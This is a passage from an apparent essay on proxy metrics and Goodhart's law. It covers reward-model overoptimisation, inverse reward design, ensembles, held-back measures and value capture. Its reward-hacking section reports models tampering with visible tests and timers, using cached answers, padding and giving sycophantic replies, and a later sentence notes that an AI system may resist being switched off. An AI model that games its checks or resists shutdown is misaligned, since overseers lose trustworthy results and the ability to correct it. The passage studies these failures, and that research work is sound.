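| Traffic | Counts speed instead of commuting time | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 |
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 |
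| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot replies | Uses a less robust reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 |

The penalty in the last column discourages the system from straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that explains why this helps. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

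true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² measures how much the situations the new policy reaches differ from the old ones. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement. A high correlation in past data is therefore reassuring only about behaviour that resembles the past.

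The results in the last column somewhat overstate how well the method works. They are the best from several kinds and strengths of penalty, judged by the true reward, and a developer who has only a proxy can't make that comparison. For pandemic rules, even the best result was far below the −2.7 reached by a system trained on the true reward.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Researchers often use "reward hacking" more broadly to mean any gain in a metric that comes from exploiting its gaps instead of doing the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning as strategies that together make a chatbot's score diverge from its quality.

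Written rubrics don't prevent this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and another language model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the verifiers' decisions but had no part in the training.

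Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent for medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent for science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The weak verifier's most common mistake was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer contained only one part. The stronger verifier made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

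Even with the stronger verifier, judges who applied the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including particular content, so adding claims raised the score even when some were wrong or irrelevant. Mahmoud and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because their evidence for it is a correlation. The judges without rubrics were language models too, and their preferences also depended on assumptions about what makes a good answer.

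*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the familiar rise and fall in performance during one training run. The researchers trained a model with medical rubrics and tested it on a separate, harder set of medical questions. Its test score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

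In programming and other work with tools, models can interfere with the test itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites METR's reports of models exploiting visible tests, using cached answers or manipulating the timer that measured their program's speed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9 per cent of attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all three. DeepSeek-V3, which developers trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that the additional training encouraged exploits, but the comparison covers only one model family. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on how easily a model can see the scoring code and on what the researchers count as an exploit.

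The problem persists in newer models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

### Wrong theories, noise and tampering

To find the source of a failure, it helps to imagine a version of the metric that records exactly what it is meant to record and that nobody can tamper with. If optimising that version would still do harm, the theory of the construct is wrong.

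Perfect speedometers would not have kept the on-ramps open, because the designer had assumed that good traffic flow means high average speed, which is false when some cars are standing still. Similarly, a perfect count of publications would still not measure their significance, and a perfect verifier would still reward answers for adding claims. OpenAI recorded GPT-4o users' thumbs-up correctly but mistakenly treated approval as a sign of benefit. More data of the same kind does not correct such mistakes, and more optimisation makes them more harmful.

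Noise, by contrast, explains why some candidates with a score of 3 disappoint. Without error, only candidates with a value of 3 would have received that score. Averaging several independent scores reduces the noise, even if the choice of what to measure stays the same.

A model that exploits the timer or looks up the answer gets a misleading score by tampering with the test. If the model had written the program itself, a score of 100 per cent on a sound set of tests could be taken at face value. Sealing off the tests prevents tampering, but the developer may still have the wrong theory of good software. METR's reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed its tests, and many of their reasons, such as missing documentation, were unrelated to cheating.

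Gao and colleagues' experiments fit better under a wrong theory of the instrument than under noise, tampering or a wrong theory of the construct. The gold model defined what a good reply was, so the construct was not in doubt. The proxy model was trained on ordinary replies labelled by the gold model and scored unusual ones inaccurately. In real training, a developer may have wrong theories of both the construct and the instrument, and the proxy's curve looks the same whichever theory is wrong.

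### When a proxy is harmless

Very few proxies are safe under unlimited optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a result by Joar Skalse and others that a proxy is "unhackable" in a strict sense only if it amounts to the true reward on a different scale. Some tasks have proxies that come close to this. If someone wants only the correct answer to a sum, a program that checks the answer leaves little to exploit, provided it can't be tampered with.

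Maximising a proxy can also lead to the best state even when the proxy leaves out a feature that matters. Neth gives an example in which true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. If neither feature can fall below 0, maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, for a utility of 10. No other allowed state does better, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility. Minimal Balance fails here, so sacrificing x is the right decision.

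In most other cases, whether a proxy is harmless depends on how strongly it is optimised. Normally distributed errors make the chosen option likely to turn out worse than its score suggested, but they don't change which option is the best bet. A proxy that correlates well with the goal is safe for small departures from familiar behaviour, and in the experiments with reward models the gold score rose before it fell. A software company that chooses the better of two models by their test scores is optimising very little. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of about 0.19 for choosing between two options, compared with about 10 for choosing the best of 60,000. But if the models' developers have already trained them on tests of the same kind, most of the optimisation took place before the company saw either score.

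## Choosing, checking and revising a metric

Developers who doubt a metric can look for a check that doesn't share its weakness. Similarly, a nurse who suspects that a child has held the thermometer against a lamp can feel his forehead, or take his temperature again while she watches. Touch is less precise than a thermometer, but the lamp hasn't warmed his forehead. Which check will help developers depends on which assumption they doubt.

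### Several measures at once

Anyone who relies on a single measure assumes that whatever it leaves out doesn't matter or will take care of itself. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a school whose score depends half on reading and half on arithmetic. Science, art and physical education then don't affect the score, and even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to cancel art lessons. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several metrics and advises organisations against combining them into one score.

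Several measures are also harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours alone, then switched to seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. But extra measures help only if they fail in different ways. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating, and it takes more time away from lessons. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) adds that several metrics for the same risk can conflict. Somebody then has to decide how much each counts, as the ministry did with income and health.

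In training, developers apply this idea by combining the scores of several reward models, known together as an ensemble. Suppose three reward models give a padded reply 9, 8 and 1, and all give a plain reply 5. The padded reply wins on the average, 6 to 5, but the plain reply wins on the lowest score, 5 to 1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three rules: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. All three almost always beat a single reward model. When the researchers picked the best of many replies, the last two rules, which are more cautious, showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

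An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members used different random seeds for pretraining, not just for fine-tuning. Even those members shared some errors that the language model could exploit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes more generally that different models can still make the same errors on the replies that optimisation produces.

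### Measures held back from training

A measure that nobody optimises can show when a metric stops tracking its goal. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward based on several other models' judgements of its solutions. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' scores kept rising. The researchers could see the fall because they had the correct answers and had kept them out of the reward.

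Most tasks have no list of correct answers to hold back. Eisenstein and colleagues instead scored a chatbot's replies with a second reward model trained on the same comparisons as the first. Training the chatbot against the first model could raise the scores that model gave without raising the second model's scores. This disagreement calls into question the assumption that the comparisons determine a single reward. The method is close to Žliobaitė's test of measurement stability. It can't reveal mistakes in the comparisons themselves, because both models learned from them.

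A held-back measure loses its value as people act on it. A developer who runs the training twenty times and keeps the version with the best hidden score is optimising for that score. Manheim describes a similar problem with people, who work out what a secret metric measures by watching who gets rewarded. Secrecy therefore works best for a metric that is used once and then replaced, like a yearly exam, though even there pupils who know the usual types of question have an advantage. Manheim also suggests choosing some of the metric's weights afterwards or at random. This makes gaming less rewarding, but people may find it unfair, and they find out late, or never, what they should have done better.

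A measure kept out of training is still not an adequate check if it depends on the same assumption as the training objective. OpenAI's user test of GPT-4o was a separate check on the thumbs-up reward, but both relied on user approval as a sign of benefit.

### Asking the people affected

In the 2000s, England's health service set hospitals targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that, by the official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of surveyed patients said they had waited less than four hours. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put trolleys in corridors and counted them as beds. Patients can misremember their waits, but their answers did not depend on what the hospital counted as a wait.

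People can also report problems that no designer thought to count. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can foresee everything users will experience, so nobody can know in advance which metrics will capture it. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts. They also recommend that an organisation involve the people most affected when it first designs a metric, as well as when it explains the results.

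This can expose a mistaken choice of construct, which a larger test set would not. In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a case that Sina Fazelpour and David Danks studied, in which machine-learning models predicted "student success". Administrators had set the targets, such as graduation and drop-out rates, but students might have cared more about their mental health or friendships.

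Consultation can fail too. According to the review *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, critics regard a narrow focus on measuring participation as tokenistic. A company that reports how many people it consulted, but not what it changed as a result, is counting participants instead of measuring their influence. The people consulted may also want incompatible things. Manheim warns that a committee with conflicting goals can settle on a metric that serves none of those goals. He recommends structured discussion, which sometimes produces a compromise everyone can accept, but concedes that it costs too much for many small decisions.

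### Treating the objective as evidence

A developer can also design a system to allow for mistakes in its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so the reward favours short routes and penalises grass. It doesn't mention lava, because she never thought of it. A robot that simply maximises this reward will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

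In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. Let r̃ be the reward she wrote and r* the one she really wants the robot to maximise. The method assumes that

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. In other words, she is more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour she would like there. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each possible r* is, given r̃. Since the training environment contained no lava, her true opinion of lava would have made no difference to the robot's behaviour in it. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should stay as uncertain about it as it was before.

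Suppose that every step reduces the robot's reward by 1, that the direct route takes 5 steps, one of them over lava, and that a detour takes 9. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −20, 0 or +20.

| True value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −25 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +20 | 15 | −9 |
| Average of the three | −5 | −9 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally assumes the lava is worth 0 and drives across it. A robot that is uncertain about the reward but maximises the average does the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour, at −9 compared with −25 for the route across the lava.

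The tests used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about a new square, because it headed for a target that both recognised. In a harder test, the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 raw numbers about each square. The method still worked well when the engineer's reward used those numbers directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the labels instead of the raw numbers, which is harder.

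Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out several limits. A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, because the table for gold would look the same as the one for lava. The true reward, or something close to it, has to be among those the robot considers. The formula allows for an engineer who makes random mistakes, but not for one with a consistent bias. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with inferring preferences from behaviour. Writing a reward is also behaviour, and the robot can't interpret it without assumptions about the mistakes people make.

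More evidence from the engineer helps with some of this; for example, the robot could ask her about lava before crossing it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as evidence about a single true reward. This was easier for the designers and led to better performance, but the robot still learns nothing about a hazard that is missing from all the environments.

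### Axioms, new proxies and stopping

Neth considers three more general responses to proxy failure and finds serious problems with each. The most radical is to stop writing down objectives and rely on the axioms of rational choice. One axiom, transitivity, says that if an agent prefers a to b and b to c, it must also prefer a to c. An agent whose preferences satisfy a full set of such axioms provably acts as if it were maximising some utility function, so it has a utility function without anyone having to construct a proxy.

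Neth objects that the axioms allow almost any utility function, so an AI system could satisfy them all and still kill everyone. A university department that maximises its number of publications also satisfies them, so they do not even rule out proxy failure. Neth argues that adding a requirement to learn people's preferences would not make the task any easier than constructing a proxy, because learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function.

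Another response is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from spending a little more of the limited resource on it. They propose a proxy that contains only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while all the others are held constant. The proxy changes as the sensitivities change. Their imaginary platform started with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being. Revenue has the highest sensitivity, and diversity and well-being tie for the lowest. Under the same limit on users' attention, optimizing revenue plus diversity raises revenue and lowers diversity until both are about 4.9, which increases utility from 18 to 19.8. Optimizing engagement plus well-being next brings both to about 5.1 and utility to almost 20, the highest possible.

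The method works because it never sacrifices a feature that matters more for one that matters less. Neth objects that the designers have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility. They left well-being out of the original proxy because it was extremely hard to measure, but now they need its exact value to know when to stop lowering it. Designers who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. Neth accepts that replacing a proxy sometimes helps, as does requiring good results on several proxies, but both approaches can still miss features that nobody can measure.

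He calls the last response "chill optimization". People pursue the best proxy they have until things seem to be getting worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to be able to tell better from worse, but this is often difficult because the harm may be delayed or affect something nobody is watching. Things may also get worse because of a natural disaster or a hostile competitor, even though the optimisation was helping. Legal or institutional commitments can keep a failing metric in place, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Things may also get worse from the first step, in which case stopping limits the damage but brings no improvement.

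*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a form of early stopping that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm. The method treats the proxy and the true reward as directions, and assumes that the angle between them is at most θ. If the direction of a small training step lies within 90° − θ of the proxy, it lies within 90° of the true reward, so the true reward rises. If θ is 30°, for example, training can safely continue while its steps stay within 60° of the proxy. In the paper's simulations, this rule always prevented the true reward from falling. But it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as harm is possible, even if unlikely. A developer who doesn't know the true reward also has no obvious way to find θ.

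Designers can also limit optimisation from the start. Manheim suggests paying salespeople a bonus for reaching a set figure instead of for every sale, so that they have less reason to pester customers. But a limit can become a target. When regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Thomas and Uminsky mention Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which takes a set of actions that people trust, such as those of a human expert, and chooses at random from the 1 per cent that score highest on the proxy, instead of choosing the top one. If the expert would do something disastrous once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 1,000. It gives up some performance, and its safety depends on the actions it starts from.

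### What carries over from thermometry

Changing the proxy when its faults appear resembles epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one. People's rough sense that things are getting worse serves as the starting standard, as touch did for early thermometers. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, sceptics often reply that the test was not what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks that moving them is often reasonable, since the test was only ever a proxy. That is fair if the sceptics can say what the old test missed and what result would satisfy them next time. If they can't, they are like a chemist who discards every ratio that isn't a whole number because it conflicts with his theory.

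Faults in an instrument seem as correctable in AI as they were in thermometry. A developer can train several reward models and compare them, much as Regnault compared thermometers, and can test whether scores change with the order or length of the replies. The analogy with thermometry is weaker in three other respects.

Regnault could check mercury thermometers against air thermometers, which work differently. For a quantity like helpfulness, developers have human ratings, reward models trained on those ratings, and AI judges chosen for their agreement with them, so the instruments are likely to share errors. Checks are more reliable where something independent is available, such as the correct answer to a sum, or the later medical records used to find what was wrong with predicting cost.

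A metric can also change what it measures. People respond to being measured, and models change when developers train them on the result, whereas publishing a standard doesn't change the temperature at which water boils. Nguyen's *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*, describes the hundred-point scale that professional tasters use for wine. They taste without food because the scores would otherwise vary too much with the dish, as a wine that suits roast chicken may be dull with steak. Since high scores sell wine, many winemakers now make big, fruity wines that do well on their own but are usually less interesting with a meal. A metric that passed a check last year may therefore fail it this year because of how people used the metric in between. Manheim recommends setting dates in advance for reviewing a metric.

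The last difference is that a better theory may not settle a dispute about values. De Luc, Dalton and Haüy disagreed about the true temperature of a mixture, and thermodynamics later supplied a definition that did not depend on any of their fluids. Nguyen contrasts health with calories, which are the same whatever anyone cares about. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, he argues that what counts as a healthy knee depends partly on what its owner wants to do. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance at a medal in two years. Nguyen wants to keep climbing into his sixties, and someone else may want to walk without pain for as long as possible. All three can agree that some injuries would be bad for any knee, and can agree on everything a scan shows, but still need different advice. More research on knees would show them the consequences of each choice but would not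 settle which one to make.

### How metrics change what people value

People revise their values as they gain experience. Nguyen first pursued harder and harder rock climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control. This is also a kind of iteration, though a result that suits one person may not suit another.

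*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) argues that metrics can interrupt the process of checking and revising them. Value capture happens when a person or group adopts a value from outside, often in the form of a metric, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. In one example, a couple on holiday in Europe would not go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps for their fitness trackers. Someone who uses a step count avoids value capture if she checks after a few months whether she feels better, and changes the target if she doesn't. Capture can be harder to notice when a scholar sincerely says that she cares about truth but judges each of her papers by how often it is cited.

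His main example comes from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings published by *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, American law schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to poor communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. The rankings depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up unusual missions. They were responding to an ordinary incentive, and their administrators' own values may have stayed the same. But Espeland and Sauder concluded from applicants' online discussions that most applicants had come to care about the rankings directly.

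This is hard to be sure of, because employers also look at rankings, so an applicant who only wants a job may make the same choices as one who cares about rank for its own sake. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer case. Its committee published the ranking with a long report explaining that the index grossly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and focused on rising in the ranking, although no reward depended on it.

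Nguyen's explanation is that data have to be portable. A teacher who writes comments on an essay can respond to what the student was trying to do and refer to their conversations in class. A letter grade leaves that out, so a distant employer can understand it and a university can average thousands of them. Land measurement involved the same trade-off. A "hide" was the amount of land that could feed a family, so measuring it required knowing the soil, the fish and the deer. Distant officials could not check such a judgement, and centralised states replaced hides with acres. Nguyen once asked a researcher building an AI to make "good art" how the team had defined good art, and the researcher said by hours of engagement on Netflix. Nguyen objected, and the team offered to use a better large dataset if he could show them one. He thinks there probably never will be one, because the ways art matters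 are not easy to record in the same form for millions of people.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports interviews with people who promote ethics in technology firms. One firm gave engagement such priority that any recommendation that might reduce it needed irrefutable numerical evidence. Several interviewees were trying to define metrics for ethics or fairness because their employers used metrics to decide what work to reward. The interviews can't show whether managers had come to value engagement for itself or were responding to their own incentives, but proposals without numbers were at a disadvantage either way.

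Value capture offers clear goals and motivation, and many people buy a fitness tracker because they hope it will change them. Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong, but he argues that people often overlook a drawback, which is that an institution has shaped the value to suit its own record-keeping.

### Judgement without numbers

Judgement without metrics also depends on theories and values, and outsiders find it harder to inspect. Nguyen's own examples support this. Expert judges of art grants for the US National Endowment for the Arts relied on their knowledge of each art form, but Congress, worried about nepotism and corruption, imposed ticket sales as a measure. Ticket sales are a poor guide to artistic merit, but anyone can check them. A judge who calls a work original also relies on a theory of originality, which an artist who loses a grant has little chance of learning.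 The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood is crude too, since some people are impaired below it and others are not impaired above it. But two police officers with breathalysers will get about the same reading, while their impressions of the driver may differ.

Numbers also made it possible to detect the bias in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. The algorithm applied one rule to everyone, so Obermeyer and colleagues could compare its scores with later illness and retrain it on a different target. The doctors who reviewed its choices corrected little of the bias, and the researchers could not run the same experiment on them to find out why. More formal kinds of judgement also have problems. Manheim notes that when programmers rate one another, they may reward whoever flatters them or looks busy.

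This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish metrics, but people who can inspect a number may not do so. In 1948, a cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued each visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents a day. Nguyen calls it "objectivity laundering" when people process a value judgement like this with enough arithmetic to make it look like a plain fact. He does not want to abandon data either. He accepts that personal accounts can be biased and trusted experts corrupt, and recommends using methods with different weaknesses to check one another. He thinks large datasets work best when the quantity is stable across contexts, can be counted by a mechanical procedure and involves no value judgement. The effect of antibiotics on bacteria comes close to meeting all three conditions, while education meets none of them well.

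### Writing down the assumptions of a tutoring metric

Suppose a company trains an AI mathematics tutor to maximise the average gain in pupils' test scores from the start of term to the end. Before training, the company can write down what must be true for a larger gain to mean a better tutor, and how it would find out if any of this were false. This applies Freiesleben and Zezulka's validation steps in advance.

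| Assumption | How it could be false | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score means that a pupil understands more mathematics | The tutor drills the types of question in the test | A held-back test with unfamiliar questions, taken without the tutor |
| The tutor caused the gain | Pupils with an unlucky first score would have improved anyway | A comparison group chosen by lot |
| The first score was honest | An earlier teacher altered it | A new test before tutoring starts |
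| What pupils learn will last | They forget it over the summer | The held-back test again in the autumn |
| The average gain is what matters | Some pupils gain at the expense of others | Results for separate groups, and discussion with pupils, parents and teachers |
| Nothing important gets worse | Pupils come to hate mathematics or lose time for science | Interviews, lesson observations and timetables |

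The second assumption can explain most of an impressive result. Suppose the company offers the tutor to pupils who scored 20 points below average, and half of the variation in scores comes from luck on the day. Those pupils are about 10 points below average in ability, so they will gain about 10 points without any help. If they gain 12 with the tutor, the tutor accounts for only about 2 of those points.

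The third has already caused trouble in schools. Thomas and Uminsky describe teachers in several American states who altered their pupils' answers, which could make an honest teacher who taught the same pupils next look incompetent. If a pupil who deserved 60 was recorded as scoring 75, and then learns enough to score 70, the record shows a loss of 5 instead of a gain of 10.

No test can settle the assumption about the average. One version of the tutor might raise every pupil's score by 5 points, while another raises half the scores by 12 and lowers the rest by 1. The second has the higher average gain, 5.5 points, so training would favour it. A school might reasonably prefer the first, but the company couldn't learn this from the scores.

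Manheim recommends a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its metric has already failed and asks how. The company might imagine the tutor giving away answers in its hints, or discouraging weak pupils so much that they miss the final test and are left out of the average. It could also decide in advance to halt training and rewrite the test if the gain keeps growing for two terms while the held-back score stays flat. That rule is much easier to agree on before anyone's bonus depends on the gain.

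The list should also state the score's purpose, because people will find other uses for it. Researchers developed a phonics check for British schools to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, and found it useful for that. According to Manheim, it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.
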